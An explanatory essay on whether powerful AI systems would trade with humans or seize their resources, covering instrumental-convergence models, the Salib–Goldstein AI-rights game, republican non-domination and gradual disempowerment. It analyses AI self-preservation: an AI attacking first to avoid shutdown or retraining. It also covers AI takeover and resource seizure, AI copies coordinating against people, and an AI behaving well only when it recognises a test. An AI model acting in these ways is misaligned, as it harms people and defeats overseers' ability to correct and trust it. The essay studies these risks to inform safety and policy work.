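In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent that trades only as long as trading brings it more than taking by force or by other means. They built the model partly to answer writers who have argued that powerful AI systems would treat people well because trade is useful for almost any goal, or would ignore us because the universe has plenty of resources.

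"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" proves theorems about a region of the universe that the agent doesn't care about. A plan is a "cheap lunch" if it gains resources in that region and replaces any it used along the way. Solar panels, for instance, take energy to make but later produce more than they took.

If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan includes some action that gains resources from the region. If the agent does care about the region, the same result holds when

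gain elsewhere > the most that the region's condition could matter to the agent

An agent can "gain resources" from a region without destroying it, for example by buying food from the people who live there. The harsher result comes from an example in which an agent uses up order in one region to create it in another. When the agent gives the human region no weight and has enough to do elsewhere, it uses up essentially the whole region. The example doesn't allow trade, so it isn't evidence that an agent would prefer taking to trading.

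Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent that could collect far more energy in the asteroid belt might still want ours. It would leave us alone only if it lost more by taking our resources than it gained. They doubt it would lose more on Earth, where each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds around 100 million more in living matter.

But their agent knows exactly what each of its actions will do, so it never risks losing a fight. The model includes other agents only if the first agent can predict the results of dealing with them. Tarsney also notes that the model relies on particular rules about how resources generate more resources. For these reasons, the model is more informative about an AI that has already won than about one deciding whether to attack.

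The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He imagines AI systems that surround the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce their energy by about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, but he won't send it to you just because he can afford to.

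We might not be able to buy the sunlight either. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if it were worth more than that to him and he couldn't get one more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepts that both sides gain from trade under comparative advantage, but points out that the calculation assumes both sides will continue to exist. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans, but Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

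In the taking condition, he expects *V* to exceed *G* because an AI could probably do more with Earth's sunlight, by its own standards, than we could do for it. He leaves out *C*, which is reasonable for an AI that can enclose the Sun, but a weaker AI would have to consider whether it might lose.

Yudkowsky says he is refuting only the argument that AI systems will spare us because the solar system is large. His figures also show how little an AI would have to care about us to spare us. Eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, use 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If an AI valued our survival at more than one part in a billion of its income, it would leave a gap for Earth's sunlight even if we had nothing to sell.

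### Why we don't trade with ants

A common reply to the hope that AI will trade with humans is that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that this comparison misses the reason we don't. Ants could do many things we would pay for, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or mending cracks in places we can't reach.

She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. A colony that size could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. Killing the ants would get us only their dirt and a few crumbs. She argues that we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. Even "leave the house and we won't kill you" would benefit both sides if the ants could understand it.

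An AI could communicate with us, so this obstacle wouldn't apply. But Grace admits that the comparison is less encouraging in another way, because ants can do things that we can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything that people can.

Her argument works best for services, because you can't force an ant to clean a pipe. But communication makes threats possible as well as offers, and people have forced other people to work for most of recorded history. Max might therefore be able to take Ann's labour as well as her land.

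Grace and Yudkowsky could both be right, because her argument is mostly about *G* and his is mostly about *V*. For example, a colony might do $5 worth of cleaning a day on a plot where a builder could make far more by putting up a house.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose changing the law to make trade the better choice. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the fact that AI systems are now property. A company whose AI has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the law will back the company. A capable AI that wanted to keep its goals would have little to lose by attacking first. They represent this with a game:

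| | AIs attack | AIs don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| **Humans don't attack** | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 they would get if neither attacked. Promising the AI that it won't be shut down arguably doesn't help much, because people could break the promise later. A contract not to attack has the same problem, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

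They therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could make either side pay if it failed to deliver. In their model, each side gains 3 from every completed exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

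That figure makes peace look easier than it is. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, so each side has to trust the other. If an exchange partner might attack at the start, trading is the better choice only when the chance of that is low enough:

| Exchanges expected | Value of trading | Trade if the chance of attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
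| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 91% |

Even after thousands of exchanges, an agent can keep what it earned and attack. To prevent this, future trade must always be worth more to the agent than an attack. If both sides know which exchange will be the last, each has a reason to attack just before it and, expecting the other to do the same, a reason to attack even earlier.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is less than the payoff from an attack. For trading to be worth more, the agents would have to be very patient or trade very often.

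They also argue that a more powerful AI generally gains more from trade, because its time becomes too valuable to spend on minor jobs. This depends on what the AI gets better at. If Max becomes twice as fast at making both food and tools, Ann's food still saves him only enough time to make 40 tools, so his gain from trade stays at 20. But the workshop on her land would now yield 60 tools instead of 30, so taking the land is worth 55.

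If Max becomes twice as fast only at making tools, Ann's food saves him enough time to make 80 tools. He gives her 20 and gains 60, so trading is slightly better for him than taking. Greater power protects Ann only if Max improves mainly at things she doesn't do.

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights wouldn't restrain an AI that could win with almost no losses, had no use for human work, or was short of energy that people also need. They would deny AI systems the rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because these rights could quickly change the balance of power.

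Critics might reply that wealth would also make an AI more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein answer that in their model an AI without rights attacks anyway, so rights can at worst delay the conflict. But that result depends on the payoffs they chose. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought 2,500 instead of 5,000, because some attacks fail, neither side would attack an opponent it expected to be peaceful. Peace would then be possible without rights, and giving an AI wealth could make things worse.

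Their most convincing point is that a fine can deter an AI that owns property and expects to keep it, but not one that owns nothing and expects to be deleted.

### What could be checked

Several of these disagreements are about facts. We can observe whether chips or energy limit the growth of AI, and therefore whether AI systems need the same things we do. We can also compare how fast AI improves at different kinds of work, which affects whether it gains more from people's labour or from their land.

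The losses from a conflict are harder to measure in advance. Tests can show how quickly people notice and stop an AI that breaks its rules, but not how a war would go. Salib and Goldstein mention that people could increase the losses by building a system that would destroy valuable resources if an AI took over. That would make taking less attractive, but an accident or a false alarm could be disastrous.

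Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But in these cases, neither side could do everything the other did and easily replace it.

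Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player. If there were several of similar strength, each might avoid stealing from people so that the others would keep trusting it. Researchers could test this now by letting AI agents trade with one another and seeing whether they avoid an agent that has cheated a person. The agents might keep trading with it, much as European states made treaties with one another while taking land from people elsewhere. A group of AI systems could similarly respect one another's property while ignoring ours.

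Law works only if someone can enforce it against the stronger party. We could find out whether courts can in practice freeze an AI's assets or cut off its computing power. If the AI came to control the courts or the police, its contracts would bind it only as long as it chose to keep them. AI systems that relied on these courts to protect their property would have a reason to preserve them, though they could also set up separate courts for themselves.

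Moral restraint might matter most, because even a little could be enough to stop an AI from taking people's resources when those are a tiny part of what it has. It is also very hard to verify, because an AI that cares about people and one that doesn't will both trade peacefully as long as they would lose more than they gained by taking. Researchers can set up small tests in which an AI would gain by stealing, but an AI that recognises a test has a reason to behave well in it.

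## Having more options while depending on another's goodwill

A strong AI might leave people's property alone and still be able to take it at any time. To see why that could matter, suppose Ann has a smallholding that gives her 50 courses of action that nobody can take away. Max then builds a town with workshops, a clinic and a railway, all run by machines he controls, and invites her to live there. She sells her land and moves. She now has 100 courses of action, but 90 depend on Max's machines, which he can switch off whenever he likes.

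Ann's option set has doubled from 50 to 100 if we count what she can reach given how we expect Max to behave, but it has shrunk from 50 to 10 if we count only what she can secure whatever he does. Max, who had no power over her before, can now remove 90 of her options.

### Freedom as non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that Ann has become less free. He is the best-known modern defender of *republicanism*, a tradition in political thought that contrasts the free citizen with the slave. Its central concern is *domination*, which means being exposed to another's unchecked ability to interfere, whether or not they use it. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, define freedom as its absence. On their account, a person is free in a choice to the extent that

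no other person or organised group has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it

Interference can mean physically stopping someone, punishing her, threatening her or deceiving her about her options.

The standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. Nobody interferes with him, but he acts only with permission that the master could withdraw. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, mentions two of Pettit's other comparisons, a horse whose rider has loosened the reins and a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them.

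The word "uncontrolled" matters because people sometimes ask for interference. In another example, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. When she makes him wait, she restricts his choice on his own terms, so she doesn't dominate him. She would dominate him if she ignored those terms and kept the key for his own good. Republicans think laws can likewise restrict people without dominating them, provided citizens control the state on equal terms.

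Nobody can have complete protection, so Lovett and Pettit suggest an "eyeball test". People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

### Counting options that someone else could close

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who measure freedom by the actions that nobody prevents, reply that their approach already explains what is wrong with the slave's position. *Positive and Negative Liberty* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003), which Carter co-wrote, describes their two-part answer.

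Part of the issue is which *combinations* of acts are possible. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, gives the example of a mugger who demands your wallet. You can keep the wallet, and you can avoid being stabbed, but you can't do both. Similarly, suppose a slave can insult his master or not, and then go to market or not. That makes four combinations. If the master would lock the gate after an insult, the slave can't insult him and then go to market. Only three combinations remain, even if the slave never insults him and the gate stays unlocked.

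The other part concerns probability. People under someone's arbitrary power are more likely to lose options than they would be otherwise. If there is a 20 percent chance that Max will switch off his machines, Ann's average number of options is

0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82

Depending on Max therefore reduces her options by 18 on average, but the remaining 82 are still more than the 50 she had on her land. By this measure, she is better off in the town unless the chance that Max switches off the machines is above 56 percent.

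The comparison changes if the risk recurs. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance every year, and that any options she loses are gone for good:

| Years in the town | Chance the machines are still on | Average number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 82 |
| 2 | 64% | 68 |
| 3 | 51% | 56 |
| 4 | 41% | 47 |
| 10 | 11% | 20 |

By the fourth year, she would have been better off with her 50 secure options. She has only an 11 percent chance of finishing a ten-year project that needs the machines throughout.

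The result also depends on what extra options are worth. With independent random rewards, 50 secure options have a POWER of 0.980, while the gamble between 100 and 10 options averages 0.974, even in the first year. But if only one of 100 courses of action is useful to her, and it is equally likely to be any of them, she has an 82 percent chance of having it with the gamble and a 50 percent chance with the land.

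Ann will have either 100 options or 10; 82 is the average. If 10 aren't enough to live on, she should care more about the 20 percent chance of having only 10 than about the average.

### What the average leaves out

Ann's average would also be 82 if the machines were perfectly safe from Max but had a 20 percent chance of being washed away by a flood. Republicans think the average misses something important, because a flood has no wishes for her to worry about. If Max were certain never to touch the switch, her average would be 100, although he could still remove 90 of her options. An exposure measure like Li and Dennis's would be 90 however kind he was.

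Lovett and Pettit don't ignore probability, but they care about a particular one. The chance that Max removes her options is

(chance that he wants to) × (chance that he succeeds if he wants to)

Republicans want to reduce the second number. Here are two versions of Max with the same overall chance:

| | Chance he wants to | Chance he succeeds if he wants to | Ann's average | Her average if he turns completely against her |
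|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kind, with nothing to stop him** | 20% | 100% | 82 | 10 |
| **Hostile, with strong courts** | 100% | 20% | 82 | 82 |

The last column is a good reason to prefer the courts, since Max's wishes, like those of the hermit with the dam, could change.

Depending on Max's goodwill can also change how Ann behaves. Suppose she can cut the risk to 5 percent by never criticising Max and by giving up nine other things that annoy him. Her average number of options is then 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 10 = 86, up from 82, so she does better on this measure by deferring to him. Carter and Kramer can reply that she was never fully free to do those ten things, because she couldn't combine them with the lower risk. Their reply accounts for the options she gives up, but republicans would also object to her having to please him at all.

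Third parties may respond to domination too. In a society that allows husbands to control their wives, employers might not offer a woman a job even if her own husband is generous. Carter and Kramer can count the job as a lost option, so this case doesn't distinguish the two views.

Garnett describes a case in which a man implants a chip in a woman's heart that lets him kill her by pressing a button, so she obeys his every order. After five years the chip fails without anyone noticing, and she goes on obeying for another five. During the second five years, she could safely defy him. Garnett accepts that this is a real gain in one kind of freedom, but argues that she is just as subject to the man's will as before. He therefore thinks we need to measure coercion separately from the options people have.

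Another philosopher, Goldwater, tries to explain the slave's position without relying on probabilities. Goldwater argues that a master necessarily interferes with his slave, just as a prison wall interferes with a prisoner even when he sits still. This is plausible for legal slavery, in which the law restricted slaves whatever their masters were like. It is less plausible for Ann, because the railway takes her wherever she asks and no law stops her.

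In practice, the two sides would often recommend the same protections. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, Carter (2008) asks whether this is because domination is the same thing as a loss of options or because the two usually occur together. The heart chip example suggests that they are different.

### Whether some group could always dominate

Simpson argues that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower him, though none could alone. Although all three are kind, the slave has reason to keep them happy, because he would suffer if two of them changed their minds. Simpson concludes that they dominate him as a group.

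The same reasoning applies to everyone less isolated than the hermit, including kings and generals, because enough other people could always join forces against them. Simpson adds that republicans can't avoid the problem by denying that unorganised groups have power, because they rely on citizens being able to resist a government together. Citizens who can do that can also act together against any one of their neighbours. He thinks freedom must therefore depend partly on other people's virtue, which Pettit wanted to avoid.

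Lovett and Pettit answer that people can act as a group only if they know that they share an aim and know how to coordinate. Suppose 100 people live near a park where a woman jogs every evening. They form 4,950 pairs, any of which might be strong enough to attack her. But two would-be attackers who don't know about each other can't plan together, and asking around would be risky. By contrast, when a Black customer entered a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, the white customers might all know that if one of them told him to leave, the rest would help to force him out. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a *capable team*, and say that it dominates him even if nobody acts.

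This distinction is useful, and worrying when applied to AI. Many copies of one system that can exchange messages instantly could become a capable team much more easily than strangers who live near a park.

But the answer doesn't remove probability from the theory. Lovett and Pettit concede that the three masters could easily learn to coordinate, and that the slave may have good reason to fear this. They say he fears the *chance* of future domination, which is close to what Carter and Kramer had said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many large groups would still count as capable teams.

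A later republican proposal is that we can ignore the possibility of a husband turning hostile if learning that he is kind wouldn't change how anyone behaves. Critics reply that this just means the possibility is unlikely enough to ignore. Moen concludes in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* that republican freedom might be possible, but its standard of protection is too vague for us to be sure.

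The objection is damaging if freedom requires that nobody could interfere. It weakens the practical advice much less, because a town where one man can act alone is more dangerous than one where he would first have to persuade a thousand others.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Ann at least knows who controls the switch. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future through the ordinary decisions of firms, governments and consumers, even if no AI tried to seize power.

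People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting, but also simply because institutions need them. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of national income, so firms need workers and customers, and the government needs taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is a large part of why institutions serve people fairly well, and that we tend to overlook it because it has always been there.

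If AI did most of the work, firms and governments would depend less on people. Firms that kept humans making the decisions would lose business to faster competitors, and students would have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to acquire. A government that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. People might try to protect their position through laws and public opinion, but the firms that gained from AI could use their growing wealth to influence both.

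Republicans would find it hard to say who dominates people in this story, because Lovett and Pettit's definition requires the dominator to be a person or an organised group, and a market is neither. But a state is an organised group, and its citizens' ability to resist it keeps it from dominating them. A general strike is a serious threat if citizens do 60 percent of the work, but the government may barely notice one if they do 1 percent. Even if it kept treating them generously and their option sets kept growing, they would then be in much the same position as the slave with the kindly master.

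Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich or get richer while AI systems direct more and more of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI has outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct the economy's resources towards its own ends.

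Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict and collective action. They describe feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that might stop it, such as voters and workers organising against AI. He expects major social upheaval to begin before the most advanced AI exists, because people expect it to arrive. A bank can collapse in the same way if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money.

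This is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail, and say little about when it could succeed. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth decline less likely, but doesn't show that people would win. If he is right about conflict, its timing matters a great deal, because strikes and tax revolts work best while the economy still needs people.

### Keeping a share of influence

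*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, considers whether people could keep their influence by copying whatever works for their rivals. The name comes from a proof in game theory that one player can't be at a disadvantage, because she could use her opponent's winning strategy herself. The assumption is that if an AI with the wrong goals has some way to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an equivalent way to gain about as much "flexible influence", which they can use later for whatever they decide they want.

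If the assumption holds, people who start with 90 percent of the world's resources should keep about 90 percent of the influence. If it fails, even a modest difference in growth can be decisive. Suppose people's resources grow by 5 percent a year and the AI's by 10 percent:

| Year | People's resources | AI's resources | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 1,032 | 1,174 | 47% |
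| 100 | 11,835 | 137,806 | 8% |

After a century, people have about 130 times as much as they started with, but only 8 percent of the total.

In the comments on the essay, the researcher Wei Dai gives several reasons why copying might fail. People can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. An AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, which puts it at a disadvantage against an AI that simply pursues a goal. Even if people kept a fair share of influence, they might not end up with what they really want.

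Christiano answers that users could ask their AI to gain flexible influence on their behalf and make sure they stay in control of it. Users needn't direct each step. Wei Dai finds this hard to reconcile with Christiano's earlier descriptions of AI that follows much narrower wishes. The objection is reasonable, because an assistant that only books appointments and fixes bugs is easier to supervise but won't keep up with a rival that plans decades ahead.

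Christiano thinks an AI would gain a one-time advantage over people who care less than it does about the distant future. For instance, if people started with 90 units of resources to the AI's 10, spent half of theirs on themselves, and then invested as well as the AI, their share would fall from 90 to 82 percent and stay there. Wei Dai isn't sure that the advantage would come only once, and notes that even a single loss could be very large. Christiano says he is particularly worried that people will hand resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

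Some strategies can't be copied. For example, an AI that doesn't care about the Earth can threaten to ruin it, but people can't credibly make the same threat.

### When relative standing matters

Whether people should worry about having only 8 percent depends on what they want to do. Max's greater wealth doesn't stop Ann from heating her house or writing a history of the valley, as long as he leaves her alone and doesn't drive up the price of what she needs.

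Contests are different. If Ann and Max take each other to court, or both want the only plot by the sea, she may lose because he can spend more, however rich she has become. Relative strength also matters in collective decisions. If Ann's party grows from 60 seats in a parliament of 100 to 80 in a parliament of 200, it gains seats but loses its majority. The future of unclaimed galaxies would also be a collective decision, unless whoever reached them first took them.

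Looking at one person's options at a time can hide this dependence. Cohen pointed out that any one worker might escape his position by starting a business, but there isn't room for all of them to do it. If 100 workers could each take one of ten openings, we would count 100 people as free to leave, but 90 of them would have to stay. In an AI economy, each person might have a chance of becoming an owner while most people have no influence.

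People's comfort and projects also depend on their relative standing when someone else can take away what they need. Ann can enjoy her 100 options without being Max's equal, but only as long as he leaves the machines on. To be safe, she needs something that limits what he can do. Courts could do this even if she had no strength of her own, and so could a rival town with similar machines, unless the two owners agreed to shut her out. Keeping her land would also have helped if Max couldn't take it. Her worst case would then have been 50 options instead of 10, and her average in the first year 90 instead of 82, even though the gap in strength between her and Max would have been the same.
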